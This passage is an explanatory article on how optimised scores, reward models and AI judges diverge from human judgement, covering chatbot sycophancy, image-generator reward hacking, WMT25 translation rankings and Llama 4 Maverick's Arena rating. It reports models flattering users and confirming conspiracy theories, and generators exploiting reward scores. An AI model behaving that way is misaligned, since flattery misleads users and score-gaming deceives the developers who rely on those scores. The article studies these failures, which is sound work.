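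Naveed and Fain gave the same model different instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended up correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the uninstructed model and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. People rated the accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.47, and they were also less satisfied with the accurate version.

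These results don't show that people prefer falsehoods, because the accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks. The instructions also affected the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so participants may have objected to its manner. More flattery didn't always raise ratings either, since the sycophantic versions rated no better than the uninstructed model, which was already fairly sycophantic. But a developer who chose among these versions by user satisfaction would have rejected the one that best withstood pressure.

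People may knowingly choose an AI for reasons other than good advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

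Ordinary use provides similar evidence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions, for instance because the model confirmed a conspiracy theory. Approval was also above average where there were signs that users had adopted a false belief. It was well below average where users had acted on the model's advice in ways that didn't reflect their own wishes, and many of those users had expressed regret.

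These data are observational, and the people who had those conversations may simply give a thumbs-up more readily. Still, the pattern matches the shopping experiment. Ratings fall once people discover the problem, so a thumbs-up signal is least reliable for harms that users don't notice. This is one way a signal like the one OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training could reward flattery.

### Flaws that several scores share

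A developer can avoid using raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and still miss the fault. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a standard reward model, built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the model to take over a user's judgement, sampled 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers. Encouragingly, the reward model had apparently not learned users' preference for such answers, but it offered no protection against them.

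We should expect a preference score to miss any quality that the labels don't capture. If two answers differ only in that quality, they should get about the same score. Training can then improve or worsen that quality as a side effect of optimizing for something else, and the developer's graph of the scores will look the same either way.

The natural precaution is to test with a second score that played no part in training or selection. This helps less the more closely the two scores' errors are correlated. In the example of the ten candidates, the winner's average score was 2.18 and its real quality 1.09. If the second score's errors are the same size as the first's but unrelated to them, the winner will average 1.09 on the second score, which reveals the inflation. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the winner will average 1.09 + 1.09ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.64, so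 half of the inflation goes undetected, and at a correlation of 1, all of it does.

Correlations of this order are common among AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The errors of any two judges had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts k judges with an average correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

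effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Because their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges on Kohli's panel are equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, well short of the near-certainty that nine independent votes would justify.

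These questions were about logic rather than taste, but Kohli found that a panel choosing the better of two responses was worth only 2.0 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are worth 3.51 independent ones, and finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed doesn't eliminate the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labelling products for online shops, 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a developer gains something by testing with another company's model.

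Yang and colleagues' experiment shows that a second score can be good enough, since their stronger judge detected the decline that the training judge missed. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports training rewards that rose while results on an independent check got worse. But agreement among several AI judges doesn't prove that their scores are right, because they may all favor confident, well-formatted answers.

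### When the bias cancels

It would be a mistake for a developer to ignore scores whenever a few careful people disagree with them, because a release decision compares two models, and a bias that affects both equally cancels out when they are compared. If an AI judge overrates the old model by 8 points and the new one by 7, its estimate of the difference is off by only 1. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes the same point about a score that is too high by a constant, which is wrong for every output but still ranks them perfectly.

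In the formula n = σ²/b², b is the bias that remains in the comparison between two models. A judge that favours long answers adds no length bias if both models write equally long ones. If the remaining bias is 1 point, a spot check needs 2,500 independent judgements to be as accurate as the score, and very few spot checks are that large.

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, studied this trade-off in machine translation, where researchers had collected thousands of human ratings for each of 261 systems. They measured how often automatic metrics favored the worse system in 1,324 pairs. The best metric was BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a translation with a human reference. After correcting for noise in the human ratings, they estimated that it was wrong on 8.6% of pairs. People had to rate about 600 translations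 from each system to do as well, and with fewer ratings the metric was more accurate despite its bias.

People had the most trouble telling which system was better when the systems were close. Wei and Jia calculated that detecting a difference of 1 point on a 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 judgements, even from an annotator who scored every translation without noise. The top five Chinese-to-English systems in a 2019 competition were within 3 points of one another. A reviewer who reads 50 translations from two such systems and prefers one has learned very little about which is better overall.

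The advantage did not carry over to summaries, where every metric Wei and Jia tested picked the wrong system in more than a quarter of pairs, and BERTScore did so in about a third. The translation result also assumes that the human ratings, many of them from crowd workers, were unbiased. Professional linguists notice different errors and sometimes rank systems differently, so the figure of 600 judgements measures how well BERTScore predicts the raters' average opinion. BERTScore may predict an expert's opinion less well.

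The translation systems also favoured the metric because their developers had little opportunity to optimise for it. The systems dated from 2016 to 2019, when BERTScore was new or did not yet exist. If a developer instead trains a new model against a score and then uses that score to compare it with the old model, the training will have increased the score's error for the new model but not for the old one, so the two errors will no longer cancel.

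## Where have scores and inspection disagreed for images, video and speech?

Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image generators, released two models a year apart whose test results did not match people's judgments. People preferred the 2023 model to its predecessors, although it scored worse than they did on a standard metric. The 2024 model had done well in internal tests, but users soon found that it often failed to draw a person lying on grass.

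### Two Stable Diffusion releases

The score in the first case was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which estimates how far generated pictures are, statistically, from real ones. An image classifier called Inception-v3 turns every picture into a list of numbers. The evaluator fits one normal distribution to the lists from real pictures and another to the lists from generated pictures, then calculates the distance between the two:

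FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Each μ is the average of a collection's lists of numbers, each Σ is a matrix describing how those numbers vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. A lower FID is better. The formula compares whole collections, so a single picture has no FID, and a few badly drawn hands barely change the score.

*SDXL* (2023), the paper on Stable Diffusion XL, compared that model with versions 1.5 and 2.1, using 10,000 captioned photographs from a standard collection. The new model had the worst FID, an automatic measure of image quality, yet human evaluators clearly preferred its pictures. A second automatic measure, of how well a picture matches its caption, improved only slightly. The paper concluded that people should judge such models.

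In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran a large study of how realistic people find generated images. They also found that FID did not reflect the realism of diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) give three reasons for FID's failings: the classifier represents varied modern images poorly, the measure falsely assumes that image features are normally distributed, and it needs a large number of images. The number of images probably matters least for SDXL, because it was the same for all three models. A simpler explanation is that FID rewards resemblance to a particular set of photographs, and many users wanted images more attractive than those.

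The people were right in this case almost by definition, because Stability AI wanted to make pictures that people like. The company also collected 17,153 votes comparing SDXL with a rival, Midjourney 5.1, and SDXL won 54.9% of them. Voters judged only how well the pictures followed the prompt, and there were just five prompts per category, so the votes are weaker evidence than 17,153 independent judgments would be.

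Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024. *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* called it the company's most sophisticated image model to date and, in a passage about preventing misuse, mentioned extensive internal and external testing. According to The Decoder's *Stability AI apologizes for disappointing Stable Diffusion 3*, the model had beaten SDXL on prompt adherence, variety, detail and overall quality in the company's first internal tests.

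Within days, users were posting pictures of badly malformed bodies, which PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) collected. These posts can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because people share the worst pictures. But the developer, Stability AI, did not dispute the fault, and acknowledged in its *License Update* that the model "didn't meet our community's high expectations". In its announcement of version 3.5 that October, which included a picture of a woman lying on grass, it said that the earlier release had not fully met the company's own standards either, as PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) reports.

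The internal tests may have been accurate. Suppose that one test prompt in 100 asks for a person lying down, and that the new model loses every such comparison but wins 60% of the others. Its overall win rate is 59.4%, so a fault that ruins a whole category of pictures lowers the win rate by only 0.6 points. A casual spot check could easily miss the fault too, because someone who checked 50 random prompts would have a 60% chance of seeing none that asked for a person lying down. Users found it because thousands of them were trying whatever they liked, and some then kept trying similar prompts.

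Unlike OpenAI, Stability AI is not known to have overruled any tester's objections before release. It also had less opportunity to undo the mistake, because it had published its model for people to download, while OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o on its own servers.

### Flawed pictures with high scores

Unlike FID, reward models are meant to pick the better of two pictures. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a small image generator, Janus-Pro, against several rewards in turn. These included the Human Preference Score (HPS), a reward model fitted to people's choices; an object detector that checked whether the requested things were present; and a language model that judged whether the picture matched the prompt.

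Training against HPS produced vivid, over-saturated pictures, while training against the detector or the language model tended to produce plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle. All the versions, including the one trained against both HPS and the detector, produced impossible things such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merging into a bear's head.

To test whether the scores could detect such faults, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of pictures, with both pictures in a pair sharing the same prompt. People labelled one picture in each pair as sound and the other as containing an artefact, meaning a visible structural error. The table shows how often each score was higher for the sound picture.

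| Score | Sound picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA (general image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Language-model judge of prompt match | 39 | 149 | 14 |

Random guessing would pick the intact picture in about 101 of the 202 pairs, give or take 14. HPS's count is within that range, so it did no better than chance on these pairs. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA did worse than chance, so they tended to score the broken pictures higher.

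The detector, by contrast, usually failed to distinguish the two pictures. It gave them the same score in 143 pairs, but when it did distinguish them, it was right 46 times out of 59. Ignoring a fault is less harmful than preferring the faulty pictures, because training a model to raise a score that prefers them encourages the fault. Neither finding measures how good these scores are in general, because the researchers chose the pairs to isolate one kind of error. On that error, though, the human judgments are hard to dispute, because whether a woman has three arms is not a matter of taste.

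Hong and colleagues then built a score for artefacts by refining the instructions to a general vision-language model, using only about 200 labelled examples. It rated the picture without artefacts higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. When they added it to the HPS training, the generator's realism on a benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58, but its aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, so a developer relying only on the aesthetic score would have rejected the change.

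### Legible lettering in a ruined picture

A more specific score can fail just as badly. Image generators often misspell words, so developers train them with software that reads the lettering in a picture and compares it with the text the prompt asked for. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect on FLUX.1, a widely used image model. Before this training, it scored 0.58 out of 1. Flow-GRPO, an existing training method, raised the score to 0.87 after 160 steps and 0.95 after 400.

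By then the lettering had crowded out the rest of the pictures. In one example, a map with a title had become a giant banner with no map. This happened partly because the reading software had trouble with slanted text. It gave only 0.50 to a picture whose words were correct and easy for a person to read. Large, upright letters were the safest way to get a high score, so the model learned to produce them.

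Twenty-one people then looked at 20 groups of four pictures, one from each version of the model, and chose the best in each group for text accuracy, match to the prompt and general quality. They could also declare a tie among the trained versions.

| Version | Reading score | Share of votes for quality | Share of votes for match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained FLUX.1 | 0.58 | 33.1% | 26.7% |
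| GDRO, the researchers' own method | 0.87 | 33.8% | 33.1% |
| Flow-GRPO, 160 steps | 0.87 | 17.9% | 16.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, 400 steps | 0.95 | 8.1% | 9.5% |

For general quality, people chose the model without the extra training about four times as often as the version with the highest score. The extra training was supposed to improve text accuracy, but people saw little benefit there, since 82.6% of the votes on it were ties. Two versions with the same score of 0.87 differed almost twofold in votes for quality, so even a developer who stopped training early could not have relied on the score to choose between methods.

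The 420 votes on each question cover only 20 groups of pictures, and the researchers were testing their own method against a competitor, so the preference for GDRO deserves some caution. The collapse of the 0.95 version is more convincing, because the comparison with the untrained model doesn't depend on GDRO.

A second automatic judge partly detected the damage. Its rating for style fell from 3.26 to 3.05 on a five-point scale, and its rating for match to the prompt fell from 3.26 to 3.12. Wang and colleagues combined the average of its three ratings, u, with the reading score, r, in a corrected score:

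corrected score = r(u − 3) + 0.2

The corrected score peaks during training and then falls, which makes it a useful warning. But it still ranks the 0.95 version (0.48) above the untrained model (0.45). That ranking can be defended, since the untrained model did spell worse. But a developer who used the corrected score to choose between them would have released the 0.95 version, which people liked far less.

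The second judge also missed a fault in another experiment, where the training reward checked for simple objects, colours and positions. The pictures lost so much detail that they became almost flat drawings, but the judge's rating for match to the prompt still rose, because prompts such as "a photo of two trains" don't mention the details that were lost.

### Finding the fault by looking

A held-out score can show that something has gone wrong without showing what. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against a new reward model and tracked PickScore, an older one they kept out of training. Both scores rose at first, but late in training PickScore stalled or fell. The researchers looked at the pictures to find out why, and saw that the image model had begun to add people no prompt had requested and to drift towards anime and illustration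 when the prompt didn't specify a style.

They support this observation with sample pictures rather than a count, so we can't tell how common either fault was. The report of unrequested people is easier to believe because Kao and colleagues saw the same fault with a different reward model, in the picture of the chef's hat and the snowball.

The drift in style is less consistent. Ban and colleagues trained another generator, FLUX.2, against a combination of preference and checklist rewards, then audited 205 of its failures. The model repeatedly added garbled writing, for instance on a napkin in a picture that should have had no text. It also repeatedly replaced requested illustration styles with cinematic photorealism, the reverse of the drift toward anime that Liu and colleagues saw. A developer testing only for unwanted anime would have missed this change.

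Ban and colleagues turned both findings into automatic detectors. If a detector finds one of the faults, the training procedure cancels any positive preference reward for that picture, so a normalised reward of +1.5 becomes 0 but one of −0.5 is unchanged. A picture without the fault gets no bonus, so the generator can't gain from learning to satisfy the detectors. When the researchers tried a bonus for passing the detectors instead, an AI judge preferred the resulting model to the original FLUX.2 only 52.6% of the time, compared with 63.5% when the detectors could only cancel rewards.

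The veto did not improve the model's overall result. The version trained before the audit won 64.2% of its comparisons, slightly more than the version with the veto, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The two versions failed mostly on different prompts. The earlier version clearly lost to the original model on 204 of 1,000 prompts and the version with the veto on 234, but they had only 92 of these prompts in common. Averaging the two versions' trained weights gave a third version, which won 66.0%.

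Arena's voters tested the models blind. The original FLUX.2 was rated 1,133, the version from before the audit 1,190, and the averaged version 1,202. The full gain of 69 points is substantial, equivalent to winning about 60% of votes against the original. But the audit could have contributed only the last 12 points, which is less than the margin of error on the final rating.

The auditors had found real faults, but removing them made no measurable difference to how much people liked the model on average. The faults are still worth removing, because someone who asks for a storybook illustration and gets a film hasn't received what they asked for, however few such users there are. But a developer can't assume that a fault seen in inspection explains a large share of users' preferences.

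The same experiments show that a preference score may be of little use on its own. The reward model was built from five million votes, yet the best generator trained only against it won just 50.7% of comparisons with the original. As training continued, its pictures left out more and more of what the prompts described, while their aesthetic ratings did not fall.

### Good pictures with low scores

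Scores can also mark down pictures that people would like. Many image scores build on CLIP, a neural network that measures how closely a picture and a text correspond. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that CLIP penalises any detail that the prompt doesn't mention. They approximate its score as

CLIP score ≈ shared information / √(information in the text × information in the picture)

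Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information. A plain picture that shows exactly those 4 units scores 4/√(4 × 4), or 1. A richer picture that shows the same 4 units and adds 5 more of light, texture and background scores 4/√(4 × 9), or about 0.67, although it leaves out nothing the user requested.

Ba and colleagues had language models expand short prompts into detailed ones, then generated pictures from both. Pictures from the detailed prompts scored lower on CLIP and on reward models built from human preferences. With one generator, the average CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and ImageReward from 0.955 to 0.914, while PickScore barely changed, from 22.03 to 22.01. Aesthetic Score, which ignores the prompt, rose from 6.56 to 6.78.

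The human side of this evidence is weaker than it first appears. In the paper's main test of accuracy, the richer picture counts as the better one by construction, so the new reward model's perfect result on those pairs shows only that it learned the rule. Even there, PickScore favoured the richer picture over the best ordinary one 75% of the time, which hardly suggests a strong prejudice against detail. (The richer pictures came from a strong recent generator, which may explain some of this.)

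Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts, but the pictures came from generators trained against the different reward models. The annotators preferred a generator trained with one of the new scores to the untrained generator 70.9% of the time, and to one trained with PickScore 61.7% of the time. These results make the diagnosis plausible but do not establish that people prefer the particular pictures that the old scores marked down.

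Whether extra detail is a fault also depends on the request. Ban and colleagues sorted 10,000 prompts by how much freedom they left the model, with about 3,100 classed as strict, 4,400 as neutral and 2,400 as open. A prompt for a trading spaceship "with no background" is strict, and "cat in red moccasins" is open. The model won 64.2% of its comparisons when they penalised unrequested additions only for strict prompts, and 60.5% when they did so for every prompt. A reviewer who objects to an added figure or a richer background should therefore check the prompt before calling it an error.

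### Faults that no single picture reveals

Demographic bias is often harder to see than the faults described so far, each of which a person could spot by looking at one picture and its prompt. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues audited six widely used scores, including PickScore, HPS and ImageReward. They left the image generators unchanged and adjusted only the random noise from which a picture starts, to raise its score. Any consistent change in the people shown would then reveal something about the score.

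After optimisation for ImageReward or HPS, a classifier labelled the people White in more than 80% of the pictures that had previously shown Black people. The prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital", did not mention race. Optimising for ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the women into men, according to a classifier. When the prompts specified the person's sex, optimising for PickScore raised the share of sexualised pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

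A reviewer could spot an unrequested nude at once, but racial bias is harder to see. A well-drawn picture of a White doctor is a good answer to the prompt and would pass any inspection that took one picture at a time. To see the bias, a reviewer has to look at many pictures together, preferably beside ones from before the optimisation.

Classifiers rather than people made these measurements, and classifiers also make systematic errors, particularly when judging something as ill-defined as perceived race. A second experiment, less exposed to this problem, used existing sets of matched pictures that differed mainly in the race or sex of the person shown, and the scores still differed consistently. For prompts about occupations, the scores tracked the share of women in each job in official American statistics. A developer who uses such a score to filter training pictures or pick the best of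 several outputs may therefore make the results more stereotyped even as the scores rise.

### Extending the evidence to video and speech

These measurements all concern still pictures, so applying them to video and speech is partly inference. At least the bias probably carries over. Abdel Magid and colleagues point to earlier work that found gender and racial preferences in the data behind HPS and PickScore and studied how preference training affects bias in video generators.

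Liu and colleagues note that a reward model for video would also have to judge consistency over time, physical plausibility, whether people keep their identity and, if there is sound, synchronisation. If a woman in a clip puts down a red cup and the cup is blue when the camera returns to it, a score that averages ratings of individual frames will miss the error, because every frame is fine on its own. A viewer who watches the whole clip will probably notice, but a reviewer who checks only a few stills could miss it too.

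For speech, the traditional human measure is the mean opinion score. Listeners rate short clips, usually from 1 to 5, and the developer averages their ratings or trains a neural network to predict them. A synthetic voice might read "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty milligrams" in a warm, natural tone. A network that predicts naturalness from the sound alone would have no basis for penalizing the error, and neither would a listener who hasn't seen the script, so the reviewer needs the text as well as the audio.

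The table below lists the measured and reported cases. Only the first two concern product releases, and there is no evidence in either that anyone had to choose between a reviewer's objection and a good score before launch.

| Case | Score | What inspection found | Outputs and people | Which proved right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, 2023 | Worst FID of three models | People clearly preferred it | 10,000 pictures for FID; company's own human evaluation | People |
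| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 2024 | Better than SDXL in internal tests | Malformed bodies | Users' posts, no failure rate | Users, on this fault |
| Janus-Pro | HPS and other rewards | Extra limbs, merged objects | 202 human-labelled pairs | People |
| FLUX.1 | Text legibility of 0.95 | Lettering swamped the picture | 20 groups of pictures, 21 people | People |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | New reward model | Unrequested people, drift to anime | Researchers' observation | Probably people; held-out score also stalled |
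| FLUX.2 | Preference and checklist rewards | Garbled text, drift to photorealism | 205 failures audited | People on the faults; little effect on average preference |
| Detailed pictures | Lower CLIP and ImageReward | Richer detail | 10 people, 300 prompts, but on other pictures | Unsettled, probably not the scores |
| Demographic audit | Higher PickScore, HPS or ImageReward | More sexualised women, fewer Black people | Classifiers instead of raters | The audit, with some doubt about exact rates |

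## Where have they disagreed for translation, chat and code?

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds an annual competition. In 2025, the organisers ranked the entries by automatic scores and later by people's judgements of the same translations. A small system called Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic score in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also judged. The human judges ranked it first among the machines in only one pair, English to Korean.

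### Two rankings of the same translations

For most languages, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, combined five measures. Two were AI judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which graded each translation without seeing a human one. The other three were neural networks trained to predict human ratings: MetricX and XCOMET, which compare the output with a human translation, and CometKiwi, which needs only the source text. Because the measures use different scales, the organisers converted each system's score x on each measure to

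z = (x − median) / (best − 25th percentile)

and averaged the results. The denominator ignores the weakest quarter of the systems, so a few terrible entries can't squeeze all the good ones together.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) based its human ranking on annotators who marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. For two language pairs, the score was calculated from the errors alone. Many annotators were professional translators or linguists. A system typically received about 400 scores per language pair, far more than a spot check provides, but each score came from someone who had read the passage closely.

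### How choosing among drafts raises a score

A language model can translate the same paragraph many times and produce a different draft each time. Many teams therefore use a metric to choose which draft to submit. In quality estimation, the metric scores each draft against the source text, and the program keeps the draft with the highest score. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, the metric compares the drafts with one another, and the program keeps the draft y that maximises

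(1/n) Σ u(y, y′)

where n is the number of drafts and u(y, y′) is the metric's score for y when another draft, y′, stands in for a human translation. The reasoning is that a mistake in one draft probably won't recur in most of the others. Of the 36 teams that entered in 2025, 11 reported using this method and nine mentioned quality estimation.

Choosing the best-scoring of several drafts, like choosing among candidate models, raises the score more than the true quality. Suppose the true quality of a system's drafts of a paragraph has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the metric's errors have the same standard deviation. The best-scoring of eight drafts will then score about 4 points above the average draft but be only about 2 points better. If a rival system writes a single draft that is truly 3 points better than the first system's average, that draft will be about 1 point better than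 the one the first system submits but score about 1 point lower.

Testing on more paragraphs doesn't correct this, because the program selects favourable errors in every paragraph. Grading with a different metric helps only to the extent that its errors differ.

The organisers had warned in their preliminary report that the automatic ranking might favour systems that choose among drafts, and said the human ranking would replace it. They had combined several measures to limit the bias, but conceded that trained metrics often agree closely with one another and that some teams had also used AI judges to optimise their systems.

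Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers trained it using reinforcement learning, with rewards from XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of a metric in the automatic ranking, and from an AI judge prompted much like the organisers' two judges. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the system did so much better on automatic scores than in human evaluation. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

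### Which systems each ranking favoured

The table compares places among the 18 machine systems that people judged in each language pair. All the translations are from English.

| Language | System | Known use of metrics | Automatic place | Human place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Training | 1 | 12 (tied) |
| Egyptian Arabic | Wenyiil | Choosing drafts | 2 | 16 (tied) |
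| Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | None | 10 | 1 |
| Egyptian Arabic | Command A | None | 15 | 2 |
| Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Training | 1 | 7 |
| Japanese | In2x | Choosing drafts | 2 | 12 |
| Japanese | Mistral Medium | None | 10 | 3 |
| Chinese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Training | 1 | 2 |
| Chinese | Algharb | Choosing drafts | 4 | 1 |
| Chinese | Claude 4 | None | 12 | 3 |
| Italian | Laniqo | Choosing drafts | 10 | 18 |

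The most striking result is for Egyptian Arabic, where people gave GPT-4.1's translations 77.0 points out of 100 and Shy-hunyuan-MT's 3.2. The likely reason is that many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect the organisers requested. Metrics such as CometKiwi typically have no information about which language the translation should be in, so they can miss this error.

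The organisers named the target language in their instructions to the AI judges, and this helped. GPT-4.1, as a judge, gave its five highest grades to the same five systems that people liked best. But it still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75 points and its own translations 84, and that modest difference disappeared when the organisers averaged the five measures. A developer who released the automatic winner would probably have given Egyptian users a translator that wrote the wrong kind of Arabic.

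In most other languages the automatic winner was a reasonable choice, though rarely the best one. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores in 15 pairs, but its median human rank in those pairs was fourth. Human raters placed Gemini 2.5 Pro first or tied for first among the machines in 13 of the 16 pairs. Releasing Shy-hunyuan-MT instead would have lowered the human score by 1.6 points in Czech and 3.2 in Russian, but by 8.5 in Estonian and 14.4 in Icelandic. Still, Shy-hunyuan-MT has only 7 billion parameters and was the best of the small open systems in ten pairs.

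Laniqo, which chose among its drafts by both methods, ranked very differently depending on the metric. In Czech, it had the second-highest XCOMET score of all the systems, but both AI judges gave it the lowest grade of the 19 systems that people also judged, and people placed it 17th. A developer who looked at the five measures separately would have seen a warning before anyone read the translations.

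Choosing drafts with a metric can still produce good translations. Algharb used the same two methods and ranked only fourth on automatic scores, but people rated its Chinese translations highest.

### How far to trust the human ranking

Automatic scores also influenced which systems people judged. In each language pair, the organisers first took the eight small open systems with the best automatic scores, then filled most of the remaining places with the highest-scoring of the other systems. IRB-MT, which qualified as a small system, ranked 22nd of 37 by automatic score in Egyptian Arabic, and human judges ranked it sixth of 18. Several larger systems with better automatic scores, such as Qwen3-235B, received no human scores in that pair, though one of them might have done equally well.

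The annotators didn't always agree with each other either. The correlation between their scores was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, but 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese. One person judged all the English-to-Czech translations. When a translation researcher re-examined 40 Serbian documents, she found that annotators had missed some words that don't exist and marked some correct passages as wrong. In her scores, Gemini, Shy-hunyuan-MT and GPT-4.1 stayed near the top, but Claude dropped.

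Individual scores can vary widely even when the annotators have relevant training. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, describes ten annotators with English degrees who each scored the same 651 translations. Their scores for a given translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points on a 100-point scale. Averaging hundreds of scores removes most of this noise, but one person's score for one passage is very weak evidence of its quality.

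Small differences in the human ranking are weak evidence that one system is better than another. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-examined eight systems from a WMT competition and found no statistically significant differences among seven of them in the official annotations, whereas a more detailed protocol sorted the eight into seven groups. Algharb's Chinese translations may not have been better than Shy-hunyuan-MT's, which scored 0.2 points less, but random disagreement can't plausibly explain a gap of 74 points in Egyptian Arabic.

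### The 2026 competition

No equivalent comparison exists for 2026, because WMT26 (2026) announced it would not release a preliminary automatic ranking. It also planned to have people judge every entry except obviously broken ones, which would remove the selection problem.

The 2026 competition did, however, test how well automatic evaluators matched people. According to the official figures that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.920 for agreement with people about which of two systems was better, where 1 is perfect. XCOMET-XXL scored 0.822, and an older version of CometKiwi scored 0.724. chrF, which only counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a human one, scored 0.890, higher than both. This may be because few teams now optimise for chrF, although the figures alone can't establish that.

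The AI judges also did best on individual passages. A year earlier, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) had reported that such judges ranked whole systems well but were worse on individual passages than metrics that use a human translation. Developers have begun to switch to AI judges. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from the AI company Cohere, uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge because the company had found that XCOMET and MetricX no longer tracked human evaluation well.

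AI judges may lose this advantage as teams start to optimise for them. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that generates a series of drafts, uses language models to compare them in pairs, and submits the winner. A similar AI judge would grade that entry too highly, for the same reason that metric scores were too high in 2025.

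### Llama 4 Maverick and the voters

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download, and advertised a rating of 1,417 on Arena, then called LMArena. The rating came from human votes and put the model in second place. But it belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation. When Arena added the downloadable model a few days later, that model ranked about 32nd.

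LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer and published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could read the answers. Many of the experimental version's replies were long, chatty and full of emojis. But when LMArena corrected for length and formatting, that version fell only from second place to fifth, so those features explain only part of its success.

A developer relying on the votes alone would have released the experimental version. This might have been sensible for a company that wanted an entertaining chatbot, since voters preferred that version's answers, but it would have been riskier for one that wanted concise help with work. The people most clearly misled were those who downloaded Maverick because of its rating, since they got a different model.

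Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one model. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before launching Llama 4. The highest of so many ratings is likely to be partly luck. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 11 points, so the top-rated of 27 identical models would be rated about 22 points too high on average.

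LMArena disputed parts of the analysis, replying that private testing was open to all developers and that new votes after a model's release correct a score that started high by luck. New votes do correct for luck, but private tests also help a developer find the variant that is best at winning votes, and new votes will keep favoring that variant whether or not it is more useful.

Access to the leaderboard's data may help in the same way. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-like prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. An AI judge picked the winners, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would have responded as strongly.

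LMArena updated its policies after the Maverick episode, and that May it began correcting for length and formatting by default. Private testing continues, so a developer who enters many variants should collect new votes on the winner before trusting its rating.

### Code that passes the tests

For code, the usual score measures whether a program passes tests, not whether people prefer it. SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a proposed change to the code) for each problem, and an automated grader runs a set of tests on the patched program.

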